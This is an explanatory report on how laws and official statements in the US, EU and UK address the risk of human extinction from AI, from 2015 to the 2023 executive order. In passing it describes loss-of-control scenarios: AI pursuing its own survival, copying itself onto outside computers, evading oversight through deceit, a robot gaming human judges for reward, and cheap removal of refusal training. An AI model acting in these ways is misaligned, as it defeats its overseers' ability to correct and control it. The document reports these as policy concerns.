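# Human Extinction from AI and the Law: What Legislation Covers, What It Leaves Out, and Why

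## What it means for a law to address human extinction

Since 2023, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies have warned in open letters and public statements that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In the best-known warning, from May 2023, hundreds of prominent people put this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Legislators in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere have passed many laws on AI over the same period, but most concern nearer and smaller harms, such as discrimination, unsafe products, or accidents that exceed a set number of deaths or dollars in damage. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary which itself argues that other AI harms are more urgent, reports that policymakers tend to dismiss the fear of extinction as overblown and speculative. Whether any law addresses extinction depends on what risk it covers and what it requires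 people to do.

### Extinction, existential and catastrophic risk

Extinction risk is the chance that all humans die. A large enough asteroid could bring that about.

Existential risk is a broader category than extinction risk. In his 2002 essay *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted a risk as existential if the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The second condition includes futures where people survive, for example under a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. The loss has to be permanent, so Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Extinction needs a similar qualifier about time. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out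 some day in any case, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is dying out early.

Legislators need to distinguish "existential risk" from "human extinction" because Congress uses the first term more narrowly than philosophers do. Philosophers also count the risk of permanent tyranny as existential, but Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) defines "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction.

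Catastrophic risk ordinarily means the risk of very large harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples of the scale. The 1918 influenza pandemic was a catastrophe in this sense. It killed tens of millions of people, but the societies it struck recovered. Recent American statutes on AI use the term for much smaller events, with thresholds of around 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

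Early human extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, and Chin treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. A law that covers accidents killing more than 50 people can, on its face, cover extinction even if no legislator considered it. But its requirements may be better suited to an accident such as a chemical leak than to human extinction.

People who think AI could cause extinction usually describe two routes. In the first, people use AI to make weapons, especially biological ones. Chin breaks the biological case into three steps: a model with the relevant capability, the release of a biological agent, and mass injury and death. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Inside Privacy's *International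 AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, drawing on the same expert review, cautions that it remains very uncertain how much such help raises the danger, because advice does not remove the practical obstacles to making the weapons. The second route is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user and nobody can readily stop it. Brookings traces this worry to the difficulty of specifying goals, because a system might treat its own survival, or control of its surroundings, as a step towards whatever goal its developers gave it. The fear is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Drafters have to know which route a law is meant to address, because the law can deter the human wrongdoer in the first route, but there may be no such person in the second.

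### Five things a law can do about a risk

Legislators can name a risk, order a study of it, require disclosure, give officials power to intervene, or prohibit the activity that creates it. They have done the first two for asteroids.

In 2008 Congress declared that near-Earth objects pose "a serious and credible threat to humankind", and cited the impact that many scientists believe wiped out the dinosaurs. The declaration is now in Title 51 of the U.S. Code, which covers national and commercial space programs. It describes the danger in terms close to extinction, but doesn't require anyone to act.

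Three years earlier, in 2005, Congress had required NASA to survey near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, with the goal of cataloguing 90 percent of them within 15 years. Mainzer (2025), in *Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer*, told Congress that NASA had missed the target because it lacked telescopes sensitive enough to spot faint and distant asteroids, and that a space telescope designed for the job was still about two and a half years from launch. Congress had made such a telescope a legal requirement in 2022, along with yearly progress reports until the catalogue reaches 90 percent. A legislature can therefore order a study of a danger it has called a threat to humankind and still wait more than two decades for the result.

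Disclosure laws apply to private parties. Since the 1980s, American factories that handle listed toxic chemicals have had to report each year how much they release into the air, water and land. The rule does not limit the releases, and leaves it to neighbours, journalists and other regulators to act on the figures.

Nuclear licensing is an example of a power to intervene. No one may run a commercial reactor in the United States until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has licensed it. The Commission can refuse a licence, and can suspend or revoke one it has granted.

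The most direct approach is an outright ban, which is how American law treats biological weapons. Developing, producing or possessing a germ or toxin for use as a weapon is a crime punishable by up to life in prison, and no testing or paperwork can make it legal.

One statute can combine several of these, and the order above is only a rough guide to strength. A ban on something nobody wants to build constrains companies less than a disclosure rule enforced by inspectors. Checking who has to act is usually more informative than the order. Naming a risk binds no one, an order to study it normally binds officials, and private companies first have duties when a law requires disclosure.

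### Which words in a law bind anyone

Only some of the words in a law create duties. American bills often open with findings, a preamble, or a statement of the "sense of Congress". These explain why Congress acted, and they generally have no legal force of their own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation*. For example, in 1993 Congress apologised for the overthrow of the Hawaiian monarchy and observed in "whereas" clauses that native Hawaiians never gave up their claims to their national lands. Hawaii's highest court relied on those clauses to stop the state from selling a tract of land. In 2009 the US Supreme Court held that this was a mistake, because such clauses do not create or rearrange rights.

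The European equivalent is the recital, a numbered paragraph of reasons near the start of a law. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* for drafters bars recitals from containing "normative provisions or political exhortations". It also bars wishes and declarations from the enacting terms, the law's binding articles.

Recitals and findings can still have legal effect. Courts turn to them when a binding provision is ambiguous. They can also help to defend a law against a constitutional challenge. When an American law restricts speech to prevent some harm, for example, the government must show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural", and judges may look to the findings for evidence. That test would be difficult to apply to human extinction, which by its nature has never happened. A statement of policy can also gain legal force if Congress tells an agency to follow it, so the exact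 wording matters more than the section's label. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1940 transport law in which Congress ordered regulators to enforce every provision with a view to its declared policy. The Supreme Court later judged the regulators' decisions against that policy.

Definitions matter much more, because they set a law's scope. An American financial law of 2010 protects whistleblowers from retaliation and defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. An employee who had reported suspected violations only to senior management claimed that protection. He was a whistleblower in the ordinary sense of the word, and a court of appeals ruled for him. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2018, holding that when Congress defines a term, courts must follow the definition even where it departs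 from ordinary meaning. By the same reasoning, "catastrophic risk" in a statute covers whatever the statute's definition covers, even if that differs from what people would ordinarily call catastrophic.

A single word in a definition can determine whether a law addresses human extinction. *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), by the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft bills for the House of Representatives, explains that a term that "means" certain things is limited to them, while a term that "includes" them may cover others too. Suppose a bill defines dangerous AI incidents. If the term "means" cyberattacks and weapons attacks, the law doesn't cover a system that escapes control without carrying out either. If the term "includes" them, a court could apply the law to that system.

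In a law's commands, "shall" requires an action, "may" permits it, and "may not" forbids it. An official who "may" block a dangerous product is also free not to. Someone must administer the command, and the drafter must decide what happens to a person who disobeys it, including whether the penalty is civil (usually money) or criminal. The House lawyers concede that some problems can't be solved this way, because the policy may be too hard to state precisely enough, impossible to enforce, or unconstitutional. In those cases, Congress can still pass a resolution that expresses a view and binds nobody. Precision is especially hard for a law on extinction from AI, since the drafter may have to describe a machine that no one has yet built.

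### Before harm and after it, state law and federal law

Duties also differ in when they apply. An ex ante rule applies before any harm occurs. The House lawyers' example of a prohibition, "A driver may not run a red light," is an ex ante rule because a driver who runs one breaks the law even at an empty crossroads. Requirements to test a product or obtain a licence are also ex ante rules. Ex post liability is responsibility to pay, or to face punishment, after harm has occurred. For example, a driver who hits a pedestrian may have to pay for the injury. Liability can still prevent harm, because people who expect to pay for damage have a reason to take care.

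In the United States, much of this liability comes from state common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. Federal law can displace state common law and statutes on the same subject, which is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) describes two main forms. Preemption is express when Congress writes a clause displacing state law, and implied when courts infer it from the structure and purpose of a federal law. Nuclear safety is an example of implied preemption, because federal regulation occupies the whole field and states cannot add safety rules of their own.

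Implied preemption can reach further than a statute's text suggests. In a 2000 car safety case, the Supreme Court held that a federal regulatory scheme barred certain state lawsuits even though the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover them. Congress can guard against this with a savings clause, which protects specified kinds of state law. Supporters of broad preemption want uniform national rules and point to the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents, Adkins and colleagues report, value state experimentation and the role of state courts in deterring harm and compensating victims.

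The dispute matters in practice for AI because the American statutes on AI catastrophes come from California and New York, and a federal law could override them without providing a comparable replacement.

### The question

The question is whether any enacted law has placed duties on AI developers because of a risk of extinction. "Enacted" excludes bills, including one that members of Congress introduced in September 2026 to ban superintelligence. "Duties on AI developers" excludes laws that only mention the danger or direct officials to study it. "Because of" is the hardest condition to test, since legislators vote for the same text for different reasons and seldom record them all. Findings and recitals aren't binding, but they are often the best evidence of what the drafters feared.

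Some laws partly address human extinction, although the common view is that none do. A 2022 US statute names human extinction and orders officials to assess global catastrophic risk, including threats from emerging technologies, but it places no duty on developers. Some later laws do bind the developers of the most capable models, and the harms they define overlap with the ways extinction might happen.

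## 2015–2022: governments set the question aside

### A letter about research, and the White House's answer

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on AI. More than 150 people signed it at first, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. The letter was milder than Hawking's and Musk's earlier warnings that superhuman AI could end the human race. Its four paragraphs focused on the good AI might do and how to avoid "potential pitfalls". Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who circulated it, wanted common ground with researchers who thought the press exaggerated the danger. The signatories asked for research, not legislation, and attached twelve pages of suggested topics, from self-driving cars in unavoidable accidents to ways of correcting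 a badly built system.

The following year, the White House held four workshops on AI, one of them on safety and control, and invited public comments. In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published its report. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies how to control superintelligent machines, reproduces the passage on extreme risk. The council's technology committee described a scenario in which superintelligent machines leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", but concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

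The committee set the question aside partly because it shared what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that machines able to match people across all cognitive tasks were at least decades away. It also thought the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI was already causing, and to fund research on the long-term ones.

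The forecast was less certain than the committee made it sound. The same document cited a survey in which half of AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040, then 24 years away, at 50 percent or more. The argument about policy was better, but it held only while the danger was remote, when research and good security are worth having whether or not the fears are justified. Once a company comes close to building human-level AI, only a government that believes the fears will want the power to stop it. The committee listed signs that general AI might be approaching, such as a single system that can handle a wide range of loosely structured tasks, but did not tie a change of policy to any of them.

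President Obama took a similar view in an interview with *Wired*. He thought it somewhat prudent to watch for benchmarks, but had told his national security team to worry about nearer threats. If people saw general AI coming over three or five decades, he supposed, they would figure out how to handle it. Some of the public comments were more dismissive. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rest on the mistaken idea that machines can become sentient. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, argued that officials should avoid alarming language because nobody had quantified the risk.

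The worried respondents MIRI quotes also mostly wanted research. Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four topics, including how to keep a system from resisting interruption. MIRI called the government's conclusions "very promising". Officials had declined to give extinction a role in current policy, but they had agreed to much of what these people wanted.

### One sentence in the European Parliament

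In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg, presented the draft of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). Most of it dealt with matters such as liability for accidents, but one recital raised the possibility of AI escaping human control and endangering humanity. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), a compilation of proposed changes from that October, contains five amendments to this recital.

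Three liberals, Marietje Schaake, Matthijs van Miltenburg and the future Estonian prime minister Kaja Kallas, proposed deleting the passage. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wanted to keep only the statement that AI could surpass human intellect. Angel Dzhambazki of Bulgaria, Notis Marias of Greece and Delvaux herself kept the reference to survival but softened the words before it. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a much shorter sentence in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*.

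| Part of the recital | Draft, May 2016 | Proposed changes, October 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | "within the space of a few decades" | Delvaux: "in a long-term perspective" | "in the long-term" |
| Event | AI "could surpass human intellectual capacity" | Marias: add "to some degree" | same words as the draft |
| Condition | "if not prepared for" | Dzhambazki: "if not closely monitored"; Voss: cut | absent |
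| Control | a challenge to humanity's capacity "to control its own creation" | Dzhambazki: add "at some future point"; Voss: cut | absent |
| Destiny | "perhaps also" to its capacity "to be in charge of its own destiny" | Voss: cut | absent |
| Survival | and "to ensure the survival of the species" | Voss: cut | absent |

The recital shrank from 63 words to 16. The adopted version essentially combines Voss's cut with Delvaux's longer time scale. It still contains the prediction that AI may surpass human intellect but no longer gives a reason for concern.

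None of the five amendments came with a written explanation, so the motives behind them can only be inferred. The three liberals also tried to delete a recital about Frankenstein's monster, which stayed in the adopted resolution, and to replace a line about a new industrial revolution with one about production costs and fundamental rights. These proposals seem to reflect a distaste for speculation more than a considered view on extinction.

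The adopted text kept some of the worry about control. In it, European Parliament members considered it essential that "humans have control over intelligent machines at all times" and asked for research into possible long-term risks. But they were only asking the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose legislation, so the resolution could not bind robot makers. The Commission could decline if it gave reasons, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). The outlet reports a vote of 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, while the European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. Delvaux told the press afterwards that she was disappointed that the parties of the centre and right had refused to consider the effect on jobs.

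The cut had no direct legal effect, but it removed a sentence that the drafters of later European laws could have cited as Parliament's own reason for concern. Voss later wrote the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), which members passed in May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The Commission had proposed the AI Act a year earlier. Members recommended that public debate focus on AI's "enormous potential to complement human labour", in the words of IEU Monitoring (2022).

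### The Asilomar principle and California

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, where they drew up 23 principles. One of the principles is that AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must receive "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact".

For *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, Conn (2017) asked six researchers and philosophers about this wording. Bart Selman of Cornell found it very reasonable because he thought the chance of disaster was certainly not zero. Dan Weld of the University of Washington endorsed it, but was uneasy that it seemed to presuppose a significant probability of AI posing an existential risk. He worried more about narrow systems with too much autonomy, like the trading program that lost Knight Capital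 $440 million in 45 minutes.

The philosopher Patrick Lin objected to the word "commensurate". Expected impact is normally the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and Lin thought this formula would fail for very large harms. In his example, a risk has a probability of 0.000001 percent. If the harm is the death of the 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected toll is 75 deaths, which would justify a modest effort. If the harm also includes the loss of everyone who would otherwise have been born later, the figure might be millions of times larger. The principle doesn't specify which figure to use. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, thought the principle used the wrong measure, because attention should go where it does the most good, and that may not be the largest risk.

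In 2018, California's legislature passed Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215, which endorsed all 23 principles as guiding values for AI development and public policy. This put the state formally on record in favour of planning for existential risk from AI. The resolution was not binding, because a concurrent resolution is only a statement by the two chambers, and the governor does not sign it.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

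Congress went further in 2022, though with many dangers in mind besides AI. In June, Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in the Senate. John Cornyn, a Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, cosponsored it. In August, the committee Peters chaired approved an amended version by voice vote.

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' explanation in *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) acknowledges that some threats could "lead to human extinction". It discusses weapons of mass destruction, climate change, pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes. AI appears in one sentence, as an example of a technology that people might abuse. It does not mention that an AI system might escape control by itself.

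The measure became law without a separate floor vote. By 11 October, its supporters had placed the text inside a Senate amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which often carries unrelated measures (Congressional Record, 2022). President Biden signed the defence act on 23 December. No member of Congress had to vote on the extinction language alone, so its passage is weak evidence of what most of them believed.

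That language also changed before enactment. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) defined "global catastrophic and existential threats" as those that could seriously harm or destroy civilisation "or lead to human extinction". The enacted definition in the U.S. Code omits extinction and covers threats that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization". The word "destroy" was also removed from the definition of global catastrophic risk.

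These edits lowered the threshold, so the collapse of a power grid might now qualify. They did not exclude extinction, which would also harm civilisation, and extinction remains in the definition of "existential risk", which officials have to assess. The definitions do not name AI. Their closest example is "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies", which is broad enough to cover both of the usual routes to extinction from AI, including an accident during development, before any release.

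The original bill would have required the President to set up an interagency committee within 90 days, but Congress dropped this requirement. Under the enacted version, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, coordinate the assessment with senior officials from other departments. The final list of participants omits the Director of National Intelligence and the chair of the Federal Reserve, who were both on the original bill's list.

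The assessment was due within a year of enactment and every ten years after that. It must contain expert estimates of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, a list of threats, including very unlikely ones, and a forecast of changes over the next decade. The Secretary is to recommend legislation where appropriate, but only to support "the evaluation and assessment" of the risk, and Congress did not expressly ask for proposals to prevent a catastrophe.

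A separate part of the Act requires officials to add to federal emergency plans a strategy for providing civilians with food, water, shelter and other basic needs in a disaster. The strategy must assume that infrastructure has failed, state governments have largely stopped working and the military is busy elsewhere. FEMA must then test it in an exercise and report to Congress. This is sensible planning for a disaster that leaves survivors, but it would be no use after human extinction.

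The Act doesn't require AI developers to test a model, report an incident or answer questions from the officials doing the assessment. It gives the Secretary no new authority beyond coordinating assessments and reports. The Senate committee had to estimate the bill's regulatory impact and found that it would have none.

### What the study found

Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned the assessment from a research centre run by RAND, a policy research organisation. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examined AI alongside asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND announced the results in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, on 31 October 2024, ten months after the statutory deadline.

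Willis and colleagues gave figures for several of the other dangers. An asteroid large enough to cause global devastation strikes about every 10 million years, and a supereruption occurs about every 15,000 years. They gave no such figure for AI. They described its likelihood as "deeply uncertain" and dependent on human decisions, with little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling to go on. Their summary of the worst consequences lists extinction for asteroids and nuclear war, but the worst outcome it lists for AI is "human disempowerment".

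They treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, because software has no physical force of its own. AI might give a malicious person the information needed for a weapon, or influence critical systems in ways that conflict with human goals. They illustrated the second problem with a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball by rewarding it whenever a human observer thought it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned the reward. They also warned that such errors may be hard to detect and that retraining can hide them.

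They nevertheless concluded that there is "simply inadequate evidence" that these effects would lead to global catastrophe in the period they studied. This does not show that the probability is low, and in their summary they could not say with confidence how much the risk from AI was changing. They advised governments to write plans for a danger once an assessment of it rests on adequate evidence, and to fund research in the meantime. Under that advice, plans for AI would wait, although they also urged governments to adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve.

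In the Act, Congress had ordered preparations for the aftermath of a disaster, but Willis and colleagues listed no measures for responding to or recovering from an AI catastrophe, because nobody knows what form it would take. They instead listed measures that would apply before a catastrophe, including human oversight of high-risk decisions, the ability to roll a system back, and a pause in AI development "until safety protocols are established". The Act gives no official the power to impose any of these on a company.

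RAND kept working on the question, and in May 2025 one of its scientists argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would be harder for AI to cause human extinction than many people assume. FEMA was responsible for much of the planning. In January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump called for the agency to be dissolved in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). The duty to report was still in the federal code in September 2026, as PolicyRisk's *Report Required* shows. Counting from the first deadline, the next assessment is due in December 2033.

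## 2023: the extinction statement and the first official replies

### A call for a pause and a one-sentence warning

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model open to the public. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the mild research letter of 2015, published a far more demanding one. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The institute's newsletter listed Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, among the signatories. Elon Musk also signed, and the number of signatures eventually reached 31,810.

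The signatories also wanted permanent rules. They asked for new regulators dedicated to AI, official tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. During the pause, companies and independent experts were to write safety protocols strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the standard of proof in a criminal trial. The signatories cited as legal precedent an international principle that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk", a much easier standard to meet. Most people think the risk from a car is reasonable, for example, but no manufacturer could prove beyond reasonable doubt that a car is safe.

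The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The closest passage is a pair of questions about whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. These follow two questions about propaganda and lost jobs.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is a single 22-word sentence, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, and the chief executives of the three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and professors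 from Chinese universities also signed, as did one sitting member of Congress, Ted Lieu of California. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

The signatories named a priority but proposed no measures. The Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text would let experts see how many others shared that concern. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, went slightly further in the press release. He said it was not too early to "put guardrails in place and set up institutions", but did not describe any.

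The statement's brevity helped it attract signatures. Altman opposed the pause that Bengio had called for in March, but both could sign a sentence that did not specify a remedy. The statement therefore gave legislators strong evidence that well-informed people took the danger seriously, but no help in drafting a bill. Critics soon objected that it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

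### Altman at the Senate

On 16 May, two weeks before the statement appeared, Altman testified under oath to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter, appeared alongside him. The transcript in the committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) shows that the subject of extinction came up and was quickly dropped.

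Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, quoted an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Blumenthal said his own biggest nightmare was unemployment, and he asked for Altman's. Altman replied about jobs, saying he expected AI to eliminate some and create better ones, and that GPT-4 was best understood as "a tool, not a creature".

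Marcus pointed out that Altman had not answered, and said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. Pressed again, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and said that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction to the senators, but he signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might, on purpose or by accident, use the technology "to kill all of us", and to name two or three rules they would impose. Their answers were the most specific proposals of the morning. Montgomery recommended transparency and impact assessments for high-risk uses. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration conducts for medicines, and an agency able to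 recall a product afterwards. Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before release, including one of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent auditors to check the results.

Self-copying matters mainly if the danger is a system that nobody can switch off. It has little to do with jobs, privacy or elections. Altman also told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he wanted licences for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to match people across most kinds of thinking, and not for the models of 2023. He thought such AI might take a long time to arrive.

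Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, liked the idea and compared it to the licensing of nuclear reactors. Montgomery did not think a new agency was needed and preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, argued that regulators usually end up serving the companies they oversee, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that the companies would "run circles around" ten new agencies if those agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked how a law would identify the models it covered. Altman replied that the easiest way was by the amount of computing power used in training, with a threshold that would have to change as methods improved. He would rather define dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents, but thought that would be harder.

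Discussion of the pause was brief. Hawley asked whether the signatories had been right. Altman said OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 and had no plans to start within six months. He argued that standards were a better approach than a "calendar-clock pause" because nobody had said what should happen when the six months ended. Even Marcus favored halting only the wide release of new systems, not their development.

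Near the end, Marcus said that the hearing had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought the attention to current risks was appropriate but asked for time on later risks too. Blumenthal, who had spoken to him privately, agreed that the more dangerous systems might be "closer than a lot of people appreciate". Congress did not pass a licensing law that year.

### Three speeches and a declaration

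Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was the first of these leaders to quote the statement. In September, in the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, she read the whole sentence to the European Parliament as a warning about "very real threats". Six years earlier, the Parliament had deleted a much vaguer reference to the survival of the human species.

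Von der Leyen's proposals were less closely tied to the warning. The first was to finish the AI Act, which she called a "pro-innovation AI law" and which the Commission had drafted two years before the statement. She also proposed an international panel of scientists, modelled on the one that assesses climate research, to study AI's risks and benefits, and she announced that European start-ups could use the EU's supercomputers. The panel was a new idea and could bear on extinction, but its task would be to inform governments, and she proposed no rules for companies beyond those already in the bill.

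The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to the same sentence more cautiously. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), the official text of his speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, he began by calling himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology, then listed dangers from chemical and biological weapons to fraud. According to the transcript in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*, he put loss of control last, as something that might happen through superintelligence in "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He quoted the extinction statement and immediately added that people did not need to lose sleep over this "right now".

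Sunak's reassurance is compatible with the statement, because a government can treat an unlikely danger as a priority so that the public need not worry about it. Congress ordered NASA to look for asteroids, for example, even though few people worry about them. But calling the danger from AI "unlikely" was a stronger claim than the statement's signatories had made, since they gave no probability.

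A week later Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". Its strongest warning is that the abilities of the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

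"Catastrophic" has its ordinary meaning here, with no threshold in deaths or dollars. The surrounding text covers both usual routes to extinction: deliberate misuse, with particular concern about biotechnology and cybersecurity, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what people want. The governments therefore accepted much of the argument behind the May statement but left out its conclusion. A milder word was probably easier for 29 participants to accept, though the governments gave no reason for the choice in the text.

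The commitments were also mild and placed no legal obligations on companies. The participants resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies that "may differ based on national circumstances". They agreed that companies building the most powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans.

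During the summit, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech at the US embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she began with cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons. She said that people call these existential threats because they "could endanger the very existence of humanity", and that they demanded global action. She then discussed harms already happening that "to many people, also feel existential". Her examples were an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit images, and a young father in prison because facial recognition misidentified him. She suggested that a flood of disinformation might be existential for democracy.

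Harris used "existential" in two senses. A wrongful imprisonment can destroy one person's life, but it is not an existential risk under either the philosophers' definition or the narrower one Congress enacted in 2022. Harris did not deny the larger danger. She wanted "AI safety" to cover "the full spectrum" of risk, which had a practical case because the same officials might test a model both for bias and for whether it could help someone with weapons.

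The difficulty comes in writing the legal duties. A patient can appeal against a faulty insurance decision and a court can free a man whom the police wrongly arrested, but appeals and compensation are useless after an extinction. Harris also left loss of control out of her account of the threats to humanity as a whole, and mentioned only what people might do with AI. However, she was firmer than Sunak or von der Leyen about voluntary promises. She called those that leading companies had made to the White House that year "an initial step", arguing that without regulation some firms would put profit before safety, and asked Congress to legislate.

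### Executive Order 14110

President Biden had already acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, two days before Harris spoke. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mostly instructed federal agencies on matters such as workers' rights, discrimination and privacy. One section told the Secretary of Commerce to require the companies building the largest models to report to the government.

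The central term was "dual-use foundation model". To fit the definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, generally without people labelling the examples. It needed at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and it had to be useful across many kinds of task. Finally, it had to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

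- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically, so as to enable powerful cyberattacks;
- making possible "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deceit or concealment.

The last example describes part of the loss-of-control route to extinction. The words "such as" introduce all three examples, so officials could have counted other serious dangers too.

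A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. Paul Scharre explained why in notes published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank. Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still has the dangerous ability, and someone else can remove the refusal training for a few hundred dollars.

This definition was hard to apply before training, when nobody knows for certain what a model will be able to do. The government wanted advance notice of training runs, so the order based the duty to report on computing power, which a company can estimate before it starts. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplications. For models trained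 mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Altman had described both approaches to Ossoff in May. The order used the one he preferred, capability, for the definition and the easier one, computing power, for the duty to report.

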